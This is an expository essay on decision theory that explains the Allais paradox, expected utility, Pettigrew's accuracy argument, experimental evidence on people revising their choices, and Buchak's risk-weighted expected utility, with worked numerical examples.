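# Risk-sensitive decision theories and whether they recommend themselves

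## Expected utility and the choices that seem to break it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know which of her options will turn out best. According to expected utility theory, the dominant account, she should choose an option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much she would value its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Some philosophers and economists think a rational person may be more cautious than this, caring about how badly a gamble could go beyond what the average already counts. They have developed rival theories, usually called risk-sensitive, that allow for such caution.

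An agent can use a decision theory to decide which rule should govern her choices. She might have to leave instructions for her stockbroker without knowing which investments will be on offer, or appoint a proxy to act for her in a situation she cannot foresee. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) argue in *Choosing How to Choose* that a cautious agent could want such decisions made by a rule other than her own, even though one would expect her to want a proxy who chooses as she would. They show that, for some ways of being uncertain about which decision lies ahead, a theory that accommodates risk recommends an option and also rules out the strategy of picking that option. They argue that expected utility theory never does this. Both the result and the dispute over its importance go back to a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. To understand those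 choices, one first needs to understand expected utility theory, which Allais was attacking.

### States, acts and averages

In the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, an agent is unsure which of several states of the world is actual. An act is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state. Ahmed gives an example in his review of *Risk and Rationality*, the book in which the philosopher Lara Buchak presents the best-known risk-sensitive theory. An agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the two states are rain and no rain. An agent who takes the umbrella stays dry and has something to carry in both states. An agent who leaves it at home gets soaked if it rains and has a dry walk with nothing to carry if it doesn't.

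Two sets of numbers describe the agent. Her credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. The utility of an outcome measures how much she values it. Write p(s) for her credence in state s and u(A, s) for the utility of what act A yields in s. The expected utility of A, or EU for short, is then

EU(A) = p(s₁) × u(A, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(A, s₂) + … + p(sₙ) × u(A, sₙ)

and the theory requires her to prefer one act to another exactly when its EU is higher.

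An agent can take 1 unit of money for sure, or she can toss a fair coin that pays 3 units on heads and nothing on tails. If each unit is worth as much to her as the last, her utilities can equal the amounts. The sure thing then has an expected utility of 1 and the coin toss has ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, so under expected utility theory she must toss the coin.

Utility has no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares it to temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An agent's preferences among gambles fix her utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. We can therefore give the outcome "no money" a utility of 0, which shortens the calculations.

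### Caution within expected utility

Many sensible people would take the sure unit, and their caution can be rational under expected utility theory if each extra pound is worth less to them than the one before. For most of us, the first thousand pounds matters more than the tenth thousand. A utility function with this property is concave, meaning that its graph rises but flattens out.

If the agent's utility is the square root of the amount, the sure unit still has utility 1, but three units now have utility of about 1.73. The coin toss, which pays three units or nothing, therefore has an expected utility of about 0.87, so she turns it down. She would prefer any sure sum above 0.75 units to the toss, even though it pays 1.5 units on average. More generally, with u(0) = 0, she prefers the sure unit whenever u(3) is less than twice u(1). An agent whose utility function is only slightly concave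 will still choose the toss.

Economists call someone risk-averse in money if she prefers a sure sum to any gamble that pays the same sum on average. An agent who maximises expected utility can be risk-averse in this sense only if her utility for money is concave, so the theory equates risk aversion with diminishing marginal utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* compares £50 for sure with a fair coin flip for £100 or nothing. Any concavity makes the £50 better. Expected utility theory requires an agent who values each pound equally to be indifferent, but Buchak objects that preferring the safe £50 seems just as reasonable for her.

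That complaint rests on an intuition that a defender of expected utility need not share. The coin example can't settle the disagreement, because some assignment of utilities will always fit the cautious choice. Allais found a pair of choices that no assignment fits.

### The Allais choices

Someone draws one ticket at random from a hundred. In one decision, the agent chooses between 1A, which pays £1 million whichever ticket is drawn, and 1B, where the agent accepts a small chance of getting nothing in return for a larger chance of getting £5 million.

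| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/100 | 10/100 | 89/100 |
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |

The other decision differs only in the last column, where £0 replaces £1 million for both options.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/100 | 10/100 | 89/100 |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

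Allais claimed that many people would choose 1A and 2B. Their reasoning is easy to sympathise with. In the first decision, 1A guarantees a million, so there seems little reason to risk getting nothing. In the second, they will very probably get nothing either way, and an 11% chance of a million feels hardly better than a 10% chance of five million.

Expected utility theory allows 1A, and it allows 2B, but not to the same person. With u(£0) = 0, the scores are:

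- EU(1A) = 0.11 u(£1m) + 0.89 u(£1m)
- EU(1B) = 0.10 u(£5m) + 0.89 u(£1m)
- EU(2A) = 0.11 u(£1m)
- EU(2B) = 0.10 u(£5m)

The term 0.89 u(£1m) appears in both top lines, so it cancels. Both decisions therefore depend on whether 0.11 u(£1m) is greater than 0.10 u(£5m). The agent must choose 1A and 2A if it is greater, and 1B and 2B if it is smaller.

Making her utilities more concave cannot justify choosing both 1A and 2B, because it affects both comparisons in the same way. With square-root utility, and with amounts counted in millions, the comparison is 0.11 against about 0.22, so she should take the riskier option both times. For her to favour 1A, £5 million must be worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as £1 million. Someone may well value money that way, but then she should also take 2A.

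### Independence and the sure-thing principle

The cancelled term is the visible trace of a general principle, which comes in two versions.

Independence is a condition on preferences between gambles with known probabilities. For any options X, Y and Z and any probability α above zero, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if she prefers "X with probability α, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability α, otherwise Z". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944, in its usual modern statement, combines independence with three other conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). If she prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third (transitivity). If one gamble lies between two others in her ranking, some mixture of the outer two must be exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity). An agent who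 meets all four conditions chooses as though she were maximising expected utility for some set of utilities, so anyone who rejects expected utility theory must reject at least one of the conditions.

The Allais choices break independence. To see how, consider what happens on tickets 1 to 11 alone. Between them they carry a probability of 0.11, and given that one of them comes up, the A options pay £1 million for sure while the B options pay £5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Call this last gamble the short gamble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) lays out, all four options are mixtures with α = 0.11:

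| Option | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m for sure | £1m for sure |
| 1B | the short gamble | £1m for sure |
| 2A | £1m for sure | £0 for sure |
| 2B | the short gamble | £0 for sure |

Independence ties both decisions to the agent's preference between the million and the short gamble, each considered on its own. If she prefers the million, she must prefer 1A and 2A, and if she prefers the short gamble, she must prefer 1B and 2B. If she is indifferent between them, she must be indifferent in both decisions. Strictly preferring 1A in the first decision and 2B in the second therefore violates independence in all three cases.

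Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, concerns acts and states and can be stated without probabilities. Under this principle, states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act the agent prefers. In the tables above, 1A and 1B agree on tickets 12 to 100, and so do 2A and 2B. Without that column, the tables for the two decisions are identical.

The argument for the principle is hard to dismiss. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, the agent's choice makes no difference to what she gets, so those tickets give her no reason to choose either way. Any reason must come from tickets 1 to 11, and those offer her the same options in both decisions. Critics answer that looking at a gamble one column at a time misses features of the whole gamble, such as certainty. The million on tickets 12 to 100 is part of what makes 1A a certainty.

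### What people do and what they may do

Allais's example raises the descriptive question of whether people really choose as he supposed, and the normative question of whether someone can choose 1A and 2B without being irrational.

Early experiments supported Allais. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found the pattern in 17 of 29 subjects in a 1974 study, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Later evidence is much weaker, though textbooks still say that most people choose this way. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the finding fragile. The pattern tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. With real money at stake, it appears in about 16% of respondents' choices, according to the summary of this work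 in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024). No laboratory will pay out £5 million, so the original choices may never be tested with real stakes.

Experiments may also exaggerate how common such violations are. Allais described a close relative of his paradox, the common ratio effect, in which a person prefers the safer of two gambles but switches to the riskier one when the experimenter scales down the chance of winning in both by the same factor. Independence forbids that switch too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) argues that the usual test, which asks people to choose from each pair and counts the switches, is biased against expected utility when choices contain some randomness. Scaling down the chances also shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options. If people make more mistakes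 when two options are nearly equal, they will make more in the scaled-down pair, and some of those mistakes will look like violations of independence.

It is also not settled why some people show the pattern. The common explanation is that people are especially drawn to certainty. Stecher and his co-authors (2020) found little support for this in their laboratory experiments and proposed instead that people are averse to receiving nothing. A very low utility for £0 would not be enough to explain the pattern. The chance of receiving nothing is one percentage point higher in 1B than in 1A, and one point higher in 2B than in 2A, so a low utility for £0 counts equally against 1B and 2B. The aversion would have to be stronger when the alternative carries no chance of receiving nothing, and expected utility theory cannot allow for that if outcomes consist only of money.

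None of these findings settles the normative question. If even one person can choose 1A and 2B with full understanding and make no mistake, then expected utility is not a requirement of rationality. But if the choices are a mistake, they remain one even if everyone makes them. Allais thought behaviour was relevant, provided it was the behaviour of people whom one has independent grounds to call rational. Otherwise he demanded only a modest consistency, which meant that an agent must be able to rank her options coherently and must not prefer a gamble that gives her a worse chance of reaching every level of prize. The choices of 1A and 2B meet both conditions.

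At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais presented Savage with choices of this kind, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. On reflection, Savage decided that his answers were wrong and the theory was right, much as someone who notices a contradiction among her beliefs gives one of them up. His response suggests testing whether other people change their minds when shown the principle they have broken. Kenneth MacCrimmon did roughly this with business executives in 1968, giving them arguments on both sides. They tended to correct their violations of transitivity but were much less likely to revise their Allais-type choices, and Slovic and Tversky later found similar resistance to revising such choices. This is awkward for anyone who hoped that reflection would lead people to accept independence, though the resistance could also mean that the argument for the principle is hard to understand.

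Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, counts three ways to respond to these choices. One can hold that they are irrational, as Savage later did. One can redescribe the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing, which removes the conflict with expected utility. Or one can deny that everyone must maximize expected utility, as Buchak does, and let each agent decide how much weight to give a gamble's worse outcomes.

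## The orthodox view: attitudes to risk belong in the utilities

Defenders of expected utility usually accept that caution can be rational, but they think it belongs in the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside what an agent ought to want. She may want money, but also safety, or never to have to blame herself for a bad bet. Defenders argue that once the utilities include all of these wants, an agent who gives a gamble's bad outcomes extra weight is counting the same concerns twice.

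This doesn't yet explain why she should take the average of the utilities rather than some other summary of them. The oldest answer appeals to repetition. If an agent faced the earlier choice between a sure unit and the coin toss a thousand times, she would almost certainly do better by tossing each time, ending up with about 1,500 units instead of 1,000. But nobody expects to face the Allais choices a thousand times, and a cautious person can accept averaging for the long run while rejecting it for a single case. Defenders therefore need an argument that applies to a single choice. Savage's argument for the sure-thing principle is one. Other defenders ask whether a cautious agent who makes several choices in a row can end up worse off in every state. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues instead from what it is to put a value on an act.

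### Values as estimates

On Pettigrew's view, the value an agent gives an act in advance is her estimate of the utility it will actually produce, much as a surveyor might estimate the height of a hill. His argument has three premises:

1. An agent should rank acts by her estimates of the utility they will produce.
2. Her estimates are irrational if some other set of estimates would be closer to the true values in every state.
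3. Unless her estimates are expected utilities, there is always such a set.

It follows that she should rank acts by their expected utility. The third premise is a theorem that Pettigrew adapts from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem measures an estimate's distance from the truth by the square of its error.

Pettigrew's premises compare two sets of estimates one state at a time, so nobody has to weigh one state against another. A simpler argument for using expectations as estimates does require such weighing. Suppose a bet has a utility of 100 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An estimate of e has an expected squared error of ½(100 − e)² + ½e², which is lowest when e is 50, the bet's expected utility. This calculation averages the errors, weighting each one by its probability, and someone who doubts that rational agents must average utilities has no reason to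 let us average errors.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, her reply to Pettigrew and Briggs, Buchak works through an example with two agents from Briggs. Eulalie maximises expected utility. Rhoda follows Buchak's theory, in which an agent starts from an act's worst utility and adds each further gain, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. Rhoda's weight is the square of that probability, so a bet that pays 100 on a fair coin is worth (½)² × 100 = 25 to her.

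| | Eulalie's value | Rhoda's value | True value if heads | True value if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 50 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 50 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Don't bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the coin lands heads, Eulalie's squared errors are 2,500, 2,500 and 0, which add up to 5,000. Rhoda's are 5,625, 625 and 0, which add up to 6,250. Each agent's total is the same if the coin lands tails, so Rhoda's estimates are further from the truth either way. (Buchak's totals are 0.5 higher for both agents because she also counts the errors in their credences.)

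The squaring matters, because the plain errors add up to the same total for Eulalie (50 + 50) and Rhoda (75 + 25). But Pettigrew has a fair reason to avoid plain errors. An agent who minimised her expected plain error would estimate the worth of a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 as 0, which ignores the chance of winning. Few people on either side would call that a good estimate.

Buchak points out another complication. Suppose Rhoda values only the bet on heads. Her 25 is closer to the truth than Eulalie's 50 if the coin lands tails. No other value for the bet would be closer than hers in both states. The theorem still guarantees a better set of estimates, but only because it treats her credences as estimates too and allows them to change. Her credence in heads would have to drop to about ¼ for the improved value to be an expected utility, although she knows the coin is fair.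 Pettigrew could reply that Rhoda has a view about the bet on tails whether or not anyone offers it to her, so the full table still applies.

In her main reply, Buchak accepts the theorem but denies that Rhoda should care about it. Rhoda will not choose a dominated act, since she will decline to bet, and no alternative is better than declining in every state. Only her list of estimates is dominated, and she has a reason to reject Pettigrew's way of scoring that list. When she evaluates a bet, she thinks it more important to be close to the truth about its bad outcomes than about its good ones. Pettigrew simply adds up the errors, which assumes that they are equally important, and Rhoda disputes that assumption.

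Buchak also rejects the first premise. She takes decision theory to be about choosing means to one's ends, which requires an agent to rank her acts. The number attached to an act measures how well it serves the agent's aims compared with the alternatives, and need not be a forecast of how the act will turn out. Rhoda could agree that 50 is the best forecast of the bet's utility and still prefer a sure 50, because the forecast leaves out how far the result might fall below it.

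This seems to me the weak point in the argument, and it is hard to see how a theorem about accuracy could repair it. The theorem shows which estimates are good, but not that a good estimate is all an agent needs in order to choose. However, if Buchak is right, we cannot think of cautious agents as trying to estimate the values of their acts accurately, at least in the ordinary sense of accuracy. Anyone who finds that picture of deliberation natural will count this against her theory.

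### Putting the disappointment into the outcome

The Allais choices may be rational even if every act's value must be an expected utility. The calculation against them works only if £0 is the same outcome wherever it appears in the tables, and a defender of expected utility can deny that it is. Someone who takes 1B and wins nothing has given up a certain £1 million, and she may find that much worse than winning nothing in a lottery she was likely to lose anyway.

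Suppose £0 has a utility of 0, £1 million a utility of 100 and £5 million a utility of 120. In the second decision, 2A has an expected utility of 0.11 × 100 = 11 and 2B has 0.10 × 120 = 12, so the agent should take 2B. In the first, 1A has 100 and 1B has 89 + 12 + 0 = 101, so she should take 1B. But if winning nothing after passing up a sure million has a utility of −200, the expected utility of 1B falls to 89 + 12 − 2 = 99, and she should take 1A. She can therefore choose 1A and 2B while maximising expected utility in both decisions.

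The disappointment has to be very great because it arises on only one ticket in a hundred. With these numbers, its utility must be below −100, so the disappointment must lower her utility by more than winning a million rather than nothing would raise it. If £5 million has a utility of 150, the disappointment's utility must be below −400. Some people may dread self-reproach that much, but probably not everyone who chooses 1A and 2B does.

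The result also depends on which outcomes disappoint the agent. If she takes 2B and sees that ticket 1 has come up, she knows that 2A would have paid her a million. If this outcome also has a utility of −200, the score of 2B falls to 10, and she should take 2A. The redescription therefore works only if losing a certain million hurts far more than losing a million she had only a small chance of winning.

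### How much redescription is too much

Nothing in the strategy so far limits which details we may include in an outcome. Suppose we always include the act that produced it, so that "a million from 1A" and "a million from 1B" count as different outcomes. Then even someone who prefers a 10% chance of a million to a 20% chance maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 2 to every outcome of the gamble she prefers and 1 to every outcome of the other. The same method works for almost any consistent ranking of acts, whatever credences we attribute to the agent. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation. If it is allowed, we can learn nothing from an agent's choices about her beliefs or about what she will choose next.

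The sure-thing principle also no longer constrains preferences, because when outcomes are described this way, no two different acts have the same outcome in any state. The defender can keep the expected utility formula, but Savage's argument no longer gives her a reason to criticise anyone.

In 1991, John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule allows distinctions based on genuine disappointment and excludes arbitrary ones. But we must then decide which preferences are rational before we can apply the theory. The rule also doesn't help someone who feels no disappointment and simply wants the guarantee.

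Pettigrew's limit is a formula given in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, which sets out the strategy. The utility of an outcome as the result of a particular act equals the utility of getting that outcome for certain, multiplied by a factor. The factor is the weight that the agent's risk function gives to the probability of doing at least this well, minus the weight it gives to the probability of doing better, all divided by the probability of doing exactly this well. The formula makes the agent's expected utilities, after redescription, equal to the values that Buchak's theory assigns. It also removes the proliferation, since only one set of credences now fits the agent's preferences, and only one set of utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit.

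Buchak had doubted that any such formula could be consistent. If two states give equally good outcomes, we can list either one first when we rank an act's outcomes from worst to best. In the version she had considered, that choice changes the utilities. In one of her examples, an outcome of the same act gets a utility of 6 on one ordering and 5 on the other. Pettigrew avoids this by treating equally good outcomes as a single group, and Buchak concedes that this answers her objection.

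The formula also fits his argument about estimates. When Rhoda bets on heads and wins, her prize has a utility of 100 × ½ = 50 after redescription. The bet's expected utility is then 25, the value she gives it, so Pettigrew need not call that value a bad estimate. He can accept every preference that Buchak accepts and still hold that rational agents maximise expected utility.

Buchak replies that the new numbers do not measure anything recognisable. She considers an act with a 0.3 chance of a utility of 3, a 0.3 chance of 5 and a 0.4 chance of 6. For Rhoda, the factors are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4. Since utility has no natural zero, we can subtract the same amount from all three utilities without changing anything about her preferences, but the redescribed utilities then change their order:

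| | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| After redescription | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Original utilities less 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After redescription | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Original utilities less 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| After redescription | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the first pair of rows, the best outcome becomes the worst. Pettigrew explains this in his post: a cautious agent who wins the top prize knows that she was lucky to get it, so she values it less than the same prize for certain. But in the last pair of rows the best outcome is the best again, and all three pairs describe the same person. If there is any fact about which of these outcomes Rhoda prefers, the redescribed utilities cannot represent it.

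A defender could treat the numbers as mere bookkeeping, but then they show only that Buchak's theory can be written as an average. They no longer show that Rhoda's caution is part of what she values, which was the point of moving it into the utilities.

Buchak and Pettigrew also disagree about what an agent may value. Buchak holds that utilities should attach to ends, and that "a million from 1A" mixes an end with the means of reaching it. Pettigrew replies in his post with an example in the spirit of Bernard Williams. If a man will die whatever I do, I may still prefer that someone else shoots him, and nobody thinks me irrational for caring how the death comes about. The comparison helps only in part, because who fired the shot is a fact about what happened, whereas the redescribed utility of a prize depends on what might have happened and how likely it was. People can care about that, as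 those who dwell on near misses do, but under the formula every cautious agent must care about it, even one who would be just as happy with her million however she had won it.

### Whether people revise their choices

When Savage found that he had broken his own principle, he changed his answers rather than redescribe the outcomes. If most people did the same after thinking it over, defenders of expected utility could treat the Allais pattern as a mistake and would have less need to redescribe outcomes.

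Slovic and Tversky tested this in 1974. They gave their subjects a version of the Allais choices, showed them arguments for the answers they had not given, and asked them to choose again. The most common response still violated the sure-thing principle. But the experiment was small, and a subject who stood by her choice may not have understood the argument against it.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to find out beforehand which principles people want to follow. Their 110 laboratory subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for gambles. For each rule, they could let the experimenters use it to choose for them or choose for themselves. They then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters had picked these gambles because earlier subjects had broken the rules when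 choosing between them. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

Independence was popular in the abstract, and 83% of subjects adopted it. Only 14% adopted its opposite, a control rule that reverses a person's preference whenever she mixes both options with a third. Yet 75% of those who adopted independence went on to violate it at least once. The experiment also included branch independence, which forbids a change of preference when one shared part of two gambles replaces another. This is the principle at stake in the Allais choices. The subjects resolved their conflicts as follows:

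| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |

The second row favours Savage's view. Subjects changed their choices in more than half of these violations, and nobody gave up the rule. But there were only 22 violations, all from a single question. When subjects violated independence itself, they most often changed neither their choices nor the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that tiredness may explain some of this, since subjects tended to leave more conflicts alone towards the end. They also note that rules about mixtures may be harder to understand.

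Their online experiment, which had 500 participants and tested only independence and its opposite, gives more reason for doubt. When participants had adopted independence but violated it, they changed their choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. Almost nobody thinks the opposite rule is a requirement of reason, so at least some of the revisions towards independence may reflect a wish to stick to whatever rule one has adopted. The difference between the two rules was not statistically significant in the laboratory either.

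The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped it in 17%. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either, at 27% and 30%. This is some evidence against the view that careful thought leads people to accept independence, although a short test measures such thought only roughly.

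According to the working paper *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to tell mistakes from intended choices, and all of them used methods that involve some "education" or "preaching". A subject who changes her mind after a lesson may have gone along with the teacher rather than seen the force of the principle.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, look for mistakes without asking anyone to revise their choices, so they have no revision rates to compare with these. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect at working out the best option, would choose differently. In experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions, they studied the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais pattern in which people switch to the riskier gamble when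 the chances of winning shrink. They also studied caution about small stakes, which Matthew Rabin had shown is hard to explain by concave utility alone.

They compared three ways of detecting mistakes and got conflicting results. When they checked whether subjects had misunderstood the options, they found no reason to attribute the common ratio effect to error, but the same check missed many plain errors in tasks that had a right answer. Subjects' reported confidence suggested error in people who did not show the effect. But low confidence was a poor guide, since people often reported it only because they didn't know whether their gamble would pay off.

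The remaining method used tasks that resemble the gambles but contain no risk. Showing the same pattern in these tasks is a mistake, and would suggest that the pattern is a mistake in the gambles too. Some subjects did show it, but many of them had wrongly thought that the riskless tasks were risky. Among subjects who understood the tasks, the effect remained strong in the real gambles but became much weaker in the riskless tasks. This fits the view that many people who show the effect are responding to risk itself, not just making arithmetic mistakes.

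Experiments like these can show that someone misread a gamble, or that she would rather follow a rule than keep a choice that breaks it. In either case she has a reason of her own to choose differently, as did Savage and the subjects who revised their choices. It is much harder to see what an experiment could show about someone who understands the gambles and the principle and still wants 1A and 2B. Bernheim and colleagues raise the same difficulty in general terms. They ask what evidence could prove that someone who understood her options and chose the best of them by her own standards should have had different standards.

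## Buchak's view: a third attitude besides belief and desire

Buchak thinks that someone who knowingly chooses 1A and 2B can be perfectly rational. In her risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory, an agent has a risk function as well as credences and utilities. The risk function represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. It enters the calculation of expected utility at one step, which is easiest to see if we first rewrite the calculation.

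### Counting upwards from the worst outcome

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) imagines a man choosing between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up.

| How the start-up does | Fails | Moderately well | Very well | Amazingly well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Utility | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The usual average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, so under expected utility theory he should just prefer the start-up. He could also start from the worst outcome and add the gains above it. He gets at least 1 whatever happens, with a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least a further 2, and a 0.01 chance of a further 1. The sum 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 is again 4.01.

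In REU, the agent applies his risk function r to each of these probabilities before multiplying. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, and he should take the stable job. If r(p) is the square root of p, the start-up is worth about 4.88 and he should join it.

For the general formula, list an act's utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

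EU(A) = u₁ + P₂ × (u₂ − u₁) + P₃ × (u₃ − u₂) + … + Pₙ × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU(A) = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it rises throughout, so a better chance of a good outcome always makes an act better. If r(p) = p, Buchak's formula is the same as expected utility theory's, so her theory permits every preference that expected utility theory permits. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak also considers functions that stay level in places. The most extreme of them gives every probability below 1 a weight of 0, so an agent who has it judges each act only by its worst possible outcome.

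The earlier choice was between a sure unit and a coin toss that pays three units or nothing. For an agent who values each unit equally and has r(p) = p², the toss is worth 0 + (½)² × 3 = 0.75, so she takes the sure unit, which is worth 1.

This function is convex, meaning that its graph gets steeper as it rises. Convex functions represent risk aversion, and concave ones represent risk seeking. The two are easy to mix up because in expected utility theory risk aversion goes with a concave utility function, and Briggs's review reverses them. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to its weight, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, so a risk-averse agent cares most about the last step to certainty.

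### The Allais choices again

The same risk function can account for the choice of 1A and 2B. Let the utilities of £0, £1 million and £5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Option 1B has a 0.99 chance of paying at least £1 million and a 0.10 chance of paying £5 million.

- REU(1A) = 1
- REU(1B) = r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- REU(2A) = r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121
- REU(2B) = r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

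The agent therefore takes 1A and 2B. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would value 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B at 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, and would take 1B and 2B.

In each decision, moving from A to B lowers the agent's chance of winning something by one percentage point. It also replaces a 10% chance of £1 million with a 10% chance of £5 million, an improvement worth 0.01 to her in both decisions. But the lost percentage point has a weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 in the first decision, where she gives up a certainty, and only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021 in the second. This is why the million on tickets 12 to 100 no longer cancels out.

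More generally, Buchak shows that an agent can make both choices only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is less than 1 − r(0.99). She takes this to mean that the risk function must be convex, which is slightly too strong. The condition only compares the function's steepness between 0.10 and 0.11 with its steepness between 0.99 and 1, so some functions that are not convex meet it.

The agent's caution can come partly from her utility function and partly from her risk function. With r(p) = p², she makes both Allais choices if £5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as £1 million. With the square-root utilities that led an expected utility maximiser to choose 1B and 2B, the ratio is about 2.24, so she chooses 1A and 2B. If she valued each pound equally, the ratio would be 5 and she would choose 1B. She would need a more cautious risk function, such as r(p) = p³, to choose 1A.

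### Where the formula comes from

Economists had this formula three decades before Buchak's book. Quiggin introduced it in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982) for gambles whose probabilities are known. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) made a small correction to his axioms.

Quiggin's idea is to transform the probability of getting at least a given outcome's value. Wakker's *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance* explains why we should not transform the probability of each outcome separately. Suppose a fair coin pays 100 on heads and 101 on tails. Squaring each probability separately gives ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101 = 50.25. An agent who did this would prefer a sure 60, although the coin pays at least 100 however it lands. Under Quiggin's method, we square the probability of getting at least 101, so the coin is worth 100 + ¼ × 1 = 100.25.

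Quiggin took the probabilities as given, while Buchak uses the agent's own credences. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa had developed Choquet expected utility, in which the agent gives weights directly to events and needs no probabilities. But a weight of ¼ on heads could reflect either doubt that the coin will land heads or caution about bets on it, and the theory cannot separate the two. Buchak wants to keep them apart because only doubt is an opinion about the coin.

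### What means-end reasoning leaves open

Quiggin's formula could be useful just as a description of how people behave, but Buchak claims that someone who follows it can be fully rational. She bases her argument on what it is to choose means to one's ends.

Buchak's argument in *Risk and Tradeoffs* begins with two people, Alice and Bob, who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself something than risk getting nothing. Alice's reason concerns how much each outcome is worth to her, while Bob's is what Buchak calls a global reason, because it concerns the gamble as a whole. An expected utility theorist must conclude from this one preference that both have diminishing marginal utility for money.

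Many philosophers would see no mistake here. They regard utilities as a convenient summary of a person's preferences, so they see no point in asking whether Bob "really" values the second $50 less. Buchak answers that people's reasons affect their other choices. If Bob cares about guarantees, he may also choose 1A and 2B, and then no utility function will fit his preferences.

To choose between means, an agent must judge how much she values each end and how likely each act is to bring it about, and she must also decide how far to trade a gamble's worst prospects against its best. The first two judgements don't settle whether she should take an act that guarantees something fairly good or one that might bring something much better. Two people could agree on every utility and every credence, and both could want as much money as possible, yet one might think a secure moderate sum serves that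 aim better while the other prefers a small chance of a fortune.

The risk function represents this decision. Buchak describes it as a measure of how an agent structures her pursuit of what she already wants. It is not a belief, since an agent can be cautious without expecting things to go badly, and it is not a desire for safety, which would belong in the utilities.

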